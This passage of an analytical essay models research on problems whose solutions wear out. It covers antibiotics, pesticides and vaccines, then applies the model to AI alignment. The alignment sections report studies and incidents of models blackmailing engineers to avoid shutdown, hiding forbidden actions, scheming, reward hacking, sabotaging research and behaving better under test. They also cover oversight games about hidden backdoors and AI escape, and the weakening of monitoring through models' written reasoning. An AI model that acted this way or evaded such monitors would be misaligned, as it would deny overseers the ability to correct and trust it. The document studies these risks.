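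With a reserve, every drug eventually serves its full life, so effective treatment is available 5/8.3, or 60%, of the time. Without a reserve, it would be available 5/(5 + 8.3), or 38%, of the time. In the earlier notation, the share of time covered with a reserve is kr/δ, up to a maximum of 100%. Each extra unit of annual effort adds k/δ to this share until it reaches the maximum, and nothing after that. If k and δ are known, the one-over-resources rule therefore does not hold at any budget.

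McClure and Day asked whether it is better to find drugs faster or to make them last longer. As in the two-state model, doubling a drug's lifespan raises the share of time covered by as much as halving the wait between drugs. But adding two years to the lifespan raises it more than taking two years off the wait. With the antimalarial figures, the longer lifespan raises the share to 84% and the shorter wait raises it to 79%. The difference is larger for the average unbroken stretch of effective treatment, which in the model rises from about 13 years to 45 with the longer lifespan and to 24 with the shorter wait.

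Making each drug last longer extends an unbroken stretch of effective treatment more than faster discovery does, because the stretch lasts for the number of drugs used in it multiplied by the life of each. Faster discovery raises only the number of drugs, while a longer life raises both factors because it also gives the next drug more time to arrive. McClure and Day found the same advantage in simulations with other distributions and with research that speeds up when the reserve of drugs runs low. They did not examine what either improvement would cost, and adding two years to a drug's life may be much harder than cutting two years from the wait for a new one.

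### A treadmill instead of a ladder

Private companies develop most drugs and many crop varieties, and income from patents pays for much of that work. In *Pests, Plagues, and Patents*, Goeschl and Swanson (2003) asked whether patents suit solutions that do not last. Economists often picture technical progress as a "quality ladder", on which each inventor starts from the rung the last one reached. Goeschl and Swanson argue that progress against pests and pathogens is more like walking on a treadmill. Using a pesticide kills the susceptible insects, the resistant ones reproduce, and the pesticide becomes less effective.

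Goeschl and Swanson distinguish two causes of faster resistance. One is the scale of use, since a widely used drug or crop variety gives resistant organisms an advantage over a wide area. Well-established results in evolutionary theory support this. The other is the speed of innovation, for which the evidence is more speculative. A rapid succession of new products might make pests adapt faster, in what biologists call a Red Queen contest, where each side has to keep innovating to stay level. Goeschl and Swanson compare this to climbing a down escalator with a loose belt, where a bigger step only brings the stairs down faster. Rapid innovation might instead slow adaptation or wipe out the pest.

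A table in Anderson and May's 1991 book on infectious diseases shows how regularly resistance appears. It lists how long it took for more than half of a population to become resistant, and it covers parasites and insects, not bacteria. Mosquitoes in various places took between one and twelve years to become resistant to DDT or dieldrin. A gut parasite of chickens took six generations to overcome one drug and 35 to overcome another. Since the parasite was the same, how quickly a solution stops working must depend on the solution as well as the pest, and researchers have some choice over the solution.

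In Goeschl and Swanson's model, each innovation multiplies productivity by a factor γ, and each adaptation by the pests divides it by γ again. If innovations arrive at rate i and adaptations at rate a, productivity grows on average by

(γ − 1)(i − a/γ)

a year. A company owns the profits from its innovation until a rival or a pest makes it obsolete. To the company, the innovation is worth

yearly profit / (interest rate + rate of rival innovations + rate of adaptation)

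Suppose an innovation earns a profit of $100 million a year, the interest rate is 5% and rivals innovate at a rate of 5% a year. The innovation is worth $500 million if pests adapt at a rate of 10% a year, and $333 million if they adapt at 20%. The paper's main result is that society should invest more in research when pests adapt faster, but companies that depend on patents invest less.

The second half of this result is hard to dispute, but the first half depends on what the investment does. In the model, society invests by keeping land out of production. That land supplies biological material for research, and it also slows adaptation because pests have less of the crop to adapt to. If the land only helped produce discoveries, faster adaptation would lower its value in Goeschl and Swanson's formula, since each discovery would add to a smaller future output. Their case for more investment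 therefore rests partly on the land's role in slowing adaptation.

The two-state model gives a case for more research too, up to a point. If a year with a working drug is worth B researcher-years, the best annual effort is

r = (√(Bkδ) − δ)/k

or zero when that is negative. Take B as 1,600 and k as 0.001. The best effort is 300 researcher-years a year when drugs last ten years and 400 when they last two and a half. It then falls, and reaches zero when they last seven and a half months, because drugs that fail so soon are not worth finding. A company with a 20-year patent that starts at launch can expect 8.6 years of sales from a ten-year drug but only 2.5 from the shorter-lived one. Between those two lifespans, society should do a third more research, while the company's reward falls by about 70%.

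In *Lost Horizons*, Goeschl and Swanson (2002) had already applied a similar argument to antibiotics. They concluded that society does best with a varied set of antibiotics that holds resistance steady. Patent races instead tend to produce drugs one after another, and each earlier discovery that is still unused weakens the incentive to find another. Patents therefore give companies little reason to build the reserve that helps so much in McClure and Day's model.

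### When low spending is a warning

If companies avoid problems whose solutions fail quickly, a high breakdown rate can cause low spending. Suppose drugs for two diseases are equally hard to find, with k at 0.001. Drugs for the first disease last ten years, and the field receives 100 researcher-years a year. Drugs for the second last one year, and the field receives only ten because nobody can make money from them. One more researcher-year a year adds 0.25 percentage points to the share of time with a working drug for the first disease and 0.10 for the second, which makes the first 2.5 times as attractive. By the one-over-resources rule, the second would be ten times as attractive, so the rule is wrong by a factor of 25.

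But low spending can also be a sign of neglect, as funders usually assume. If drugs for the second disease also lasted ten years, and companies neglected it only because the patients were poor, the gain would be 0.83 points. A funder can tell these cases apart by checking how long the last few solutions worked before looking at how much the field spends.

A fast breakdown rate is less of a problem when each replacement takes little effort. Influenza changes so quickly that manufacturers regularly have to update the vaccine, but they know how to do it. In the model, a high k makes up for a high δ.

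### Research that keeps yields where they are

Sparger, Norton and colleagues (2013), in *Is the share of agricultural maintenance research rising in the United States?*, estimated that about 40% of U.S. agricultural research was maintenance, meaning work that replaces deteriorated knowledge to keep productivity from falling. The share had been about a third twenty-five years earlier. They also modeled maintenance spending and found that it depends on research funding, climate, insect and pathogen control, and farmers' choices about what to produce.

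The share could have risen without crop varieties failing faster, because the same amount of maintenance each year takes up more of a shrinking budget. Sparger and colleagues note that a changing climate may also add to that work. Their figure is more than a decade old, so the share may have changed since.

Either way, a maintenance share of this size makes budget cuts more damaging than they look. Suppose maintenance takes $40 of every $100 and still needs $40 after a cut. Cutting the budget by a third, roughly the fall in U.S. public spending on farm research since 2002, would reduce the money for new gains from $60 to about $27, or by more than half. A larger cut could stop yields from growing. A funder who judged the programme only by how much yields rose would see no value in the $40, although yields would fall without it.

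### How long antibiotics last

One in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 resisted antibiotic treatment, according to *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025), a Pan American Health Organization release about a World Health Organization (WHO) report. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in over 40% of the combinations of bacteria and antibiotics that WHO monitors, typically by 5 to 15% a year. More than 40% of *E. coli* and over 55% of *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, two common causes of bloodstream infections, now resist the first-choice drugs. Almost half of all countries reported no data for 2023, and those with the worst problems often lacked the laboratories to measure them.

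These figures also show a weakness of the two-state model, because antibiotics rarely fail all at once. A drug that no longer works on two-fifths of infections still cures many patients, if doctors can find out in time which infections it works on. The breakdown rate is best read as the rate at which a drug loses its value, and the date of "failure" depends on how much resistance counts as failure.

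Published timelines for penicillin resistance differ depending on whether they measure when it first appeared or when it became common. *Advancements in alternative approaches to address antimicrobial resistance in bacterial pneumonia*, a 2025 review, gives four years from clinical introduction to the appearance of resistance. Kennedy and Read (2017), in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, report that after six years most samples of *Staphylococcus aureus* in British hospitals were resistant. Resistance to vancomycin took much longer to appear. Doctors began using the drug in 1958, and resistant enterococci, a group of gut bacteria, appeared in 1988.

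Bacteria seem to develop resistance to newer antibiotics sooner after launch, which would mean that δ is rising. Witzany, Bonhoeffer and Rolff (2020), in *Is antimicrobial resistance evolution accelerating?*, found this pattern in the widely cited dates that McClure and Day had also plotted. They tried to trace the antibiotic dates to their original sources but could not verify many of them. They could trace most of the dates for antifungal drugs, and the trend remained. The acceleration is therefore reasonably well supported for antifungals but unproven for antibiotics.

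Even a real trend toward earlier reports of resistance would have more than one explanation. Laboratories now find resistance earlier because they look harder for it, so drugs may be lasting as long as they ever did. A more worrying explanation is that many new drugs are variations on old ones, so bacteria may already carry genes that protect against them. Witzany and colleagues think both explanations deserve investigation.

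Some laboratory evidence supports the worrying possibility that resistance to a new antibiotic can exist before its launch. *ESKAPE pathogens rapidly develop resistance against antibiotics in development in vitro* (2025) describes experiments with 13 antibiotics introduced after 2017 or still in development. Four dangerous bacteria, including *E. coli*, developed clinically relevant resistance within 60 days of exposure, and the mutations responsible already exist in natural populations. These experiments don't predict how long a drug will remain effective in hospitals. But if resistant strains are circulating before a drug is launched, then by a strict standard it never solved the problem, and neither did the wheat variety whose breeders missed a rare strain of fungus.

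*Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatric Infections*, a 2026 review, cites a global study that attributed 1.14 million deaths in 2021 to bacterial resistance and associated 4.71 million with it. According to Robles Aguilar (2026), in *P86 1990–2021 trend in fatal burden from infections resistant to antibiotics*, the smaller figure counts deaths that would have been avoided if the same infections had responded to drugs, and the larger counts deaths that would have been avoided if the infections had never happened. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a funder of new antibiotics, since a perfect drug makes a resistant infection treatable but doesn't prevent it. Deaths attributed to resistance could reach 1.91 million a year by 2050 if current trends continue.

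### Why so few new antibiotics arrive

WHO's *Analysis of antibacterial agents in clinical and preclinical development* (2025) lists 90 antibacterial products that were in clinical trials or awaiting approval in February 2025, down from 97 in 2023. Regulators had approved four products since the previous count, and developers had withdrawn ten. Only 15 of the 90 qualify as potentially innovative, and just five of those work against the bacteria that WHO ranks as most critical. In March 2026, WHO published descriptions of the antibiotics it most wants companies to develop and warned again that few candidates target priority bacteria.

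Counting approvals overstates the discovery rate. Between July 2017 and February 2025, regulators approved 17 new agents against priority bacteria, or about one every five months. But WHO's *Antimicrobial resistance* notes that only two belonged to a new chemical class, or about one every four years, and one of these, lefamulin, comes from a class that vets had used before. New classes matter because of cross-resistance, in which bacteria that have adapted to one drug also survive another. WHO's table does not confirm that any of the 16 conventional drugs among the 17 is free of cross-resistance. Some of them may therefore have lost part of their effectiveness before they are first used.

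The pipeline may be thin because new antibiotics are hard to find or because companies have little reason to look. In the model, hard science means a low k and weak incentives mean a low r. Either one lowers kr and lengthens the wait for a new drug, so the wait alone doesn't identify the cause. A funder needs to know the cause because it affects how much extra research helps. Suppose drugs last ten years and a new one takes 20 years to arrive. If the field has only 50 researcher-years a year, adding one more raises the share of time with a working drug by 0.44 percentage points. If the field already has 500 and the science is ten times harder, adding one more raises that share by 0.044 percentage points.

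There is strong evidence that companies have weak incentives to develop antibiotics. Eswaran and Gallini (2017), in *Can Competition Extend the Golden Age of Antibiotics?*, note that a heart drug that was safe and effective 30 years ago still is today, though a better one may have displaced it. An antibiotic becomes less effective as people use it, and sales of rival drugs can also make it less effective. They cite estimates that investment in cancer drugs earns three times the return of investment in antibiotics, and investment in neurological drugs seven times. Pfizer, Eli Lilly and several other large companies have closed antibiotic laboratories, although Pfizer is still among the three large companies that do much of the remaining work. GSK has 30 products in development, and Pfizer and Shionogi have eight each, according to *Report highlights ‘spots of progress’ in a challenging landscape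 for new antibiotics*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

Small companies have taken over much of the early research. WHO found 232 preclinical programmes, and 90% of the companies involved had fewer than 50 employees. The number of programmes suggests that scientists have not run out of ideas. Plazomicin shows more clearly that an antibiotic can succeed scientifically but fail commercially. U.S. regulators approved it in 2018, but it is now so hard to obtain that WHO doubts anyone will carry out the planned studies in children.

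Still, money would not remove every obstacle. The shortage of drugs without cross-resistance suggests that k is low for the discoveries that matter most, even if it is high for variations on old drugs. Extra funding that paid for any new approval would probably buy more of these variations. Eswaran and Gallini suspect that cross-resistance may be the main cause of the decline in investment. If so, the scientific and commercial explanations would be hard to separate, because a biological problem would be ruining the market for new drugs.

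Better research tools, including AI systems that design candidate drugs, would raise k only through the stages they speed up. If design took a fifth of the effort behind a new drug, eliminating that effort would raise k by a quarter. Trials would still take as long, and the drug would fail as quickly unless its designers had also selected for a low breakdown rate.

### Using drugs more carefully

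Doctors can slow the breakdown of existing drugs by using them less, but this helps patients only if doctors cut the right uses. In the earlier example of a field with 100 researcher-years a year, a drug is available half the time. If δ is proportional to the amount of the drug in use, refusing it to half of all patients at random halves δ and makes the drug available 67% of the time. But it now reaches only half the patients, so the share of illnesses treated falls from 50% to 33%. If half of all doses had been going to people who gained nothing from them, cutting those doses would instead raise the share of illnesses that can be treated from 50% to 67%, without harming anyone's health. Diagnostic tests can identify these people, so they can be as valuable as new drugs.

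Patients and doctors have little incentive to limit antibiotic use on their own. Jia and Ma (2026), in *Antibiotic resistance, drug prices, and entry*, model resistance as a future harm from present use. The best policy gives a patient the drug today only if that patient gains more than later patients lose. Competition between sellers keeps prices low, which leads to overuse. A monopolist takes future losses from resistance into account because it will bear them itself, but it also charges more. Jia and Ma find that consumers can be better off under either competition or monopoly, and that health plans which ration drugs do better than ordinary price competition.

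Eswaran and Gallini disagree with the common proposal to give antibiotics longer and broader patents, which would let one company profit from keeping its drug effective. They conclude that if cross-resistance is low, competition can keep both drugs effective for longer, because each takes some of the other's sales and so slows resistance to it. If cross-resistance is high, each company's sales make the other's drug less effective, and broad patents work better. Because patents that encourage careful use may pay too little for research, Eswaran and Gallini would add subsidies or prizes that do not depend on how much of the drug a company sells.

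How far careful use can lower δ in practice is uncertain. *Lessons from oncology*, a 2026 paper on managing resistance, points out that researchers have proposed many strategies but rarely compared them in farming or public health, where experiments are hard to repeat across populations. Cancer is easier to study because resistance evolves separately in each patient. The best success so far has also been within individual patients. HIV soon becomes resistant to a single drug, but combination therapy has kept working for patients who take it reliably, because the virus has to become resistant to several drugs at once.

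### Solutions that last

If δ fell to zero, the first success would be permanent. Vaccines have come closest to this. Most human vaccines still protect people decades after their introduction, and smallpox no longer exists because no strain evolved that could spread between vaccinated people. Kennedy and Read attribute this durability to two differences between vaccines and drugs. A vaccine acts before an infection has grown, when few organisms can mutate and a mutant is unlikely to be passed on. It also prompts the immune system to attack many targets, while a drug usually attacks very few. After a tetanus booster, for instance, a healthy person has about 100 different antibodies against the toxin.

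The exceptions fit this explanation. The hepatitis B vaccine relies almost entirely on one target of nine amino acids, and single mutations let the virus escape. In chickens, two generations of vaccine against Marek's disease prevented illness but not infection or transmission, so the virus went on multiplying and adapting in vaccinated birds. Kennedy and Read see no reason for complacency about new vaccines with few targets. Researchers also cannot always make a vaccine, as the long efforts against HIV and malaria have shown. But prevention can achieve a lot where it is possible. Deaths from resistant infections among children under five fell by more than half between 1990 and 2021, and the paediatric review credits this largely to immunisation, infection prevention and better access to care.

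Some researchers hope to build the same durability into drugs. *Exploring the principles behind antibiotics with limited resistance* (2025) tests the idea that such a drug needs to damage the bacterial membrane and block a second process at the same time. Three such candidates met only limited resistance in laboratory experiments on *E. coli* and other dangerous bacteria. The developers of daptomycin also hoped to limit resistance, but Witzany and colleagues note that the first resistant bacteria appeared two years after its launch.

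A durable solution can be worth pursuing even if it is much harder to find. In the worked example, keeping an effective drug available two-thirds of the time takes 200 researcher-years a year for as long as the disease exists, or 10,000 over 50 years. A lasting vaccine could take ten times as much work as one ordinary drug and still require no more than the succession of drugs over that period, although patients would have to wait for it. The search for a vaccine also meets Cotton-Barratt's original conditions much better, because past work still counts and success would be permanent. Research on short-lived drugs for a disease could therefore be crowded while the search for a permanent solution is neglected in the sense that the one-over-resources rule requires.

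## Alignment of increasingly capable AI systems

AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend, may require more effort while researchers work on it because companies keep releasing stronger systems. Researchers disagree about how much more work a stronger system takes to align.

Besides the companies and the alignment work itself, two other things may raise the required effort. If a system tried to avoid correction, researchers would have to overcome its resistance, which would get harder with each more capable release. A method that aligned last year's model may also fail on this year's, as a drug fails when bacteria become resistant.

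Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, has drawn a chart of views on how hard it would be to align superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its scale runs from trivial to impossible, with the development of the steam engine and then the Apollo programme in between. The chart fits Cotton-Barratt's model well because it concerns a single unknown, the difficulty of aligning one final system. But it doesn't show how the required effort changes as AI systems approach that level, and researchers have given roughly three answers to that question.

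### A jump that breaks earlier methods

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the required effort to increase suddenly at some point, which he calls the "sharp left turn," when a system's abilities start to carry over to almost every kind of task but its alignment does not carry over nearly as well. He thinks this would probably break many of the alignment properties the system had before.

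His argument relies on errors in reasoning being easier to correct than errors in goals. Bad reasoning leads to visible failures, such as a program crashing or a prediction proving wrong, and the lessons apply in every field. A system whose goals are slightly off can pursue them with excellent reasoning, so nothing comparable corrects it. Developers can also check capability against test scores or revenue, but they depend on human judgement to check alignment. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares add that engineers can only test their methods on systems too weak to take over, but the methods have to work on systems strong enough to do so. Wheat breeders similarly cannot test against a disease strain that has yet to evolve, though they can try again after a bad harvest.

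If plausible estimates of the difficulty span four orders of magnitude, a hundredfold jump in the required effort lowers the chance of success by 50 percentage points. Like steady growth before a deadline, however, the jump doesn't change the value of one more researcher-year, provided that total effort stays above the lowest plausible requirement.

This changes if the jump also wipes out earlier work. Suppose a field has done 5,000 researcher-years of work, and only 1% of it will still count after the jump. Another year spent on the existing methods adds 0.01 useful researcher-years, while a year spent on methods that would survive the jump adds a full one. For a funder who agrees with Soares, the choice between kinds of alignment research therefore matters more than the field's total budget. Soares reviewed the main research proposals to explain why he thinks the field neglects the problem.

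### A finish line short of superintelligence

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that people may only have to build an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts, rather than align a superintelligence by themselves. He calls such a system an "alignment MVP", after the "minimum viable product" for alignment that Jan Leike proposed in 2022. In 2023, OpenAI set itself the similar goal of building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher.

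Carlsmith argues that an alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and that some developers who could not build the superintelligence might still build the MVP. He also expects developers to have at least some time to build an MVP before they could lose control, because an AI system capable of escaping human control would probably also be capable of top-level alignment research.

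He describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems speed up the development of stronger AI systems. In the other, safe access to AI systems speeds up making the next ones safe. He fears that the first loop could run at full speed while safety research still depends on slow and scarce humans.

If Carlsmith is right, the problem up to the finish line is fixed and has a deadline. The target is a system about as good as a top human researcher, and the deadline is the date when AI-driven progress outpaces human researchers. The deadline form of the one-over-resources rule then applies, with z as the total effort the field will have put in by that date. Past the finish line, the required effort may keep rising, but the supply of researchers also rises.

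How useful that supply is depends on how well people can check the research. In much of capabilities research, they can check whether a score went up. Experiments and mathematics are harder to judge, but people have a good record of judging them. They can check conceptual work, such as philosophy or reasoning about unprecedented situations, mostly just by thinking about it, and Carlsmith considers their record there much weaker. Alignment needs both experimental and conceptual work. Carlsmith would automate the experimental part first, then use it to improve the methods for checking the conceptual part.

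Carlsmith takes several possible failures seriously. A scheming AI system, one that secretly pursues its own aims, might sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. Developers might also have a good alignment MVP but give it too little time or computing power. Another objection applies even without scheming. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers a plan in which developers build agents for experimental alignment research and confirm that the agents are not scheming. By the paper's definition, an agent can pass that check and still have isolated faults, such as reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing the job properly. An agent that reward hacks could produce a persuasive but wrong safety result.

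Early evidence suggests that the two loops are not starting at the same time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Later that month METR reported on two tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Designing evaluations is everyday safety work, and judging philosophical arguments is close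 to the conceptual research that worries Carlsmith. Models may soon do better on these two tasks, and two tasks are limited evidence, but for now AI seems to help more with making models capable than with some of the work of checking them.

### Models that already know what people want

A third group of researchers expects the required effort to rise only slightly with capability, or to fall. A more capable model is better at inferring what people mean, so it is less likely to take instructions too literally, an old worry about AI. For example, it is less likely to respond to a request to end cancer by killing the patients. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued similarly in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They pointed out that training data are full of human moral judgements, which a model learns early, before it can do much harm.

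One part of the problem seems to have become easier. Nobody has written the concrete description of human values that Cotton-Barratt had in mind, but developers may no longer need it, because current language models can usually predict what a person would find acceptable.

A model can know what people want without acting on it, so optimists about alignment must also claim that training can make a model act on what it knows without much more work as the model improves. Current models give this claim some support. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, considers most of them "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. The computer scientist David Dalrymple finds them more aligned than he expected, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, though his range for existential risk from AI still starts at 5%.

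People can think well of present models and still worry about future ones, as that 5% and Hubinger's own title suggest. Leike told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because models are not yet really superhuman. Hubinger agrees that the crucial difficulty will be overseeing systems smarter than people. Good behaviour today is therefore strong evidence against a steady, steep rise in the required effort, but weak evidence against Soares's jump, because his theory also predicts that things go fairly well until the jump.

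### How fast effort would have to grow

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for METR that task horizons double about every 3.6 months, or rise roughly tenfold each year. A task horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

Suppose that the required effort grows as a power of the horizon H:

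D = D0·(H/H0)^γ

Here γ is the percentage by which the required effort rises when the horizon rises by one per cent. In Soares's view, γ would be enormous around the turn, while the most optimistic researchers would put it close to zero or below. Nobody has measured γ. If the horizon rises tenfold a year, total effort must grow by a factor of 10^γ a year to keep up.

Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, which is growth of 26% a year. The last column of the table shows how much output per researcher would still have to grow each year, whether through AI labour or better methods, if the number of researchers keeps growing at this rate.

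| γ | Growth in effort needed each year, horizon up tenfold | Growth in effort needed each year, horizon up threefold | Growth needed in output per researcher, horizon up tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3-fold | 1.1-fold | None |
| 0.25 | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold | 3-fold | 8-fold |

If γ is 0.1, hiring at the recent pace is just enough. If it is 0.5, each researcher's output would have to grow 2.5-fold every year, which no field achieves by training people better. AI labour might provide that growth for a while. But if people still have to do a fifth of the work, for example because they can't trust AI systems to judge conceptual research, researchers can never become more than five times as productive, however fast AI does the rest. At 2.5-fold growth a year, they would reach that limit in less than two years.

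If AI does nearly all the safety research, the comparison changes. Let its yearly output grow as the horizon to the power λ, starting from r₀ at horizon H0, and let the horizon grow at a rate c, which is 2.3 a year at the tenfold pace. Once the horizon is far above H0,

total safety work done by horizon H ≈ r₀·(H/H0)^λ/(λc)

The required effort grows as H^γ, so safety research catches up with it if λ is greater than γ and falls behind if λ is smaller, however fast AI progresses. The rate c affects only how much work is complete at a given level of capability. Carlsmith's hope depends on the same condition, that AI becomes better at safety research faster than stronger AI makes safety harder. METR's results on judgement tasks suggest that λ may be low for part of the work.

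The horizon is an imperfect measure of capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If alignment gets harder as a model's actual capability grows, γ was probably lower over the first increase than over the second, and no constant value fits both.

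The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves, at least on METR's own tasks. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The table depends only on growth, so an error of that kind doesn't affect it.

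Progress may be slower on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. The threefold column in the table shows the effect of slower growth. In that column, at a γ of 0.5, the field would have to grow by 70% a year, which is fast but not unheard of.

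Nobody knows γ for alignment as a whole, but it is easy to work out for one small part, measuring how long tasks take people. Testers do this by paying skilled people to complete the tasks. If two people each do a set of 50 tasks, the work takes 3,200 hours when each task lasts 32 hours and 32,000 hours when each lasts 320. The work grows in proportion to task length, so γ is exactly 1. Testers can avoid this growth by giving up human comparisons or estimating the times, but they then know less about what they have measured. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that fast AI development and soaring computing costs were putting pressure on safety testers just as capabilities were getting harder to measure.

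### Overseeing a stronger system

If people can't check a very capable system directly, they may be able to have a weaker system they trust check it. The best measurements of how this gets harder as systems become more capable come from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They set language models against each other in four games where one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. In one game, a model hides a backdoor in a computer program and the overseer inspects the code.

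Engels and colleagues rated each model's general ability, and its skill on each side of each game, with Elo scores, the system that chess players use. An overseer with score E_G beats an opponent with score E_H with probability

p = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

This is the economists' contest formula with m = 1 if you write each side's strength as 10^(E/400). With a 400-point disadvantage within a game, the overseer faces odds of ten to one against, or about a 9% chance of winning.

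The team then projected how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability. They let the overseer work in stages, using each newly checked system to check a stronger one, and chose the best number of stages.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Projected success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
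| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the rest, but a judge who guesses at random would get 50%. In general, success falls further as the system under oversight gets stronger. Based on these figures, oversight becomes much harder if the strongest systems get further ahead of the ones people trust.

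The same experiments are more encouraging if the gap in ability stays constant. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did, so their chances get better if both sides improve by the same amount. Only Backdoor Code showed the opposite pattern, and there the abler saboteurs mostly wrote more backdoors that worked, without making them harder to spot. A company that always had a trusted overseer nearly as capable as its best system might need little extra effort for oversight from one generation to the next.

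These figures are projections from fitted lines, and the one for Backdoor Code is hard to reconcile with the matches, in which even the strongest saboteurs did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest overseers. The models were also playing roles assigned by their instructions. Checking in stages also has a weakness, because every stage has to succeed. Engels and colleagues give a formula for how long control lasts if a single failure is permanent. If each new system brings a 10% chance of failure, the chance of still being in control falls below half after seven systems, or three and a half years at two systems a year. After a permanent failure, nobody would be in a position to find the next solution.

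In *Interactive Monitoring* (2026), a monitoring model questioned an agent about its observed behaviour, and the experimenters recorded how often the agent completed a side task it should not have been working on. Intensive questioning made this less frequent in all six pairings where the monitor scored lower than the agent on general capability. On the tasks common to all three monitors, the reduction was smallest with GPT-4.1-mini, by far the weakest of them. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the capability gap, because each monitor chose its own questions and asked them at its own rate. Still, the results suggest that weaker systems can provide useful oversight for some time after they fall behind the systems they monitor.

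Most monitoring also relies on the reasoning that models write before they act, and this method is becoming less reliable. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

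AI alignment is the clearest case so far of a problem whose required effort grows during the work. Reading a model's reasoning takes very little effort, but if it stops working, researchers will have to replace it with tools that inspect the model's internal activity. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has already moved much of its effort from a long-term programme of understanding neural networks to work that should help within 6 to 18 months. It has also spent much time on forensic investigations of incidents in which Claude and other models attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. A funder who counted all this as progress on a fixed problem would overestimate how much closer it brings the field to a solution.

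### How far good behaviour carries over

If alignment training in one kind of situation also improves behaviour in very different ones, developers need much less of it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after earlier research had shown that models from several companies sometimes behaved terribly in fictional dilemmas. Some models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

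Kutasov and colleagues compared the obvious remedy, training a model on scenarios that resemble the test, with training it to advise users who face ethical dilemmas. The advice was very different from the test, where the model itself faces the dilemma. Yet 3 million tokens of advice (a token is a short piece of text) improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. The advice also improved behaviour in a separate assessment, where those scenarios had helped little. Documents about the principles Claude should follow, combined with stories of AI systems behaving well, cut misbehaviour in the dilemmas to less than a third of its previous level.

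The advice achieved the same result with one twenty-eighth of the training data, so a better method can greatly reduce the required effort, at least in data. This saving does not count the time researchers spent finding the method, which may have been years.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a set of principles before giving them ordinary alignment training, which substantially reduced misbehaviour in dilemmas. But two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which principles the earlier documents described. Developers therefore can't tell from good behaviour in training how a model will behave elsewhere, and they have to control more than the final stage of training.

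Lindsey is more pessimistic about present practice. He wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, because Lindsey was describing the usual result and they found some methods that generalize unusually well on particular tests. Both accounts come from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing progress, so Lindsey's admission is perhaps the stronger evidence.

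Neither result measures γ, because carrying over to a new situation is different from carrying over to a stronger model. The nearest evidence compares model generations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on artificial dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved in situations far from its training. Claude Opus 4.5 and later models misbehaved in such situations much less often. One might have expected the reverse if stronger models always took more work to align. But Anthropic changed its training methods as well as its models, so the improvement could come from more effort, better methods or greater capability.

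A cleaner experiment would apply the same alignment training to a series of increasingly capable models, then record how much more work each one needs to reach the same low rate of misbehaviour. The slope on a logarithmic plot of that work against capability would estimate γ. The estimate would apply only to models weaker than people, not to a jump beyond that level. This measurement is getting harder to make because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, as UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes, and may behave better in a test than in use.

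### When solving a visible problem brings deployment forward

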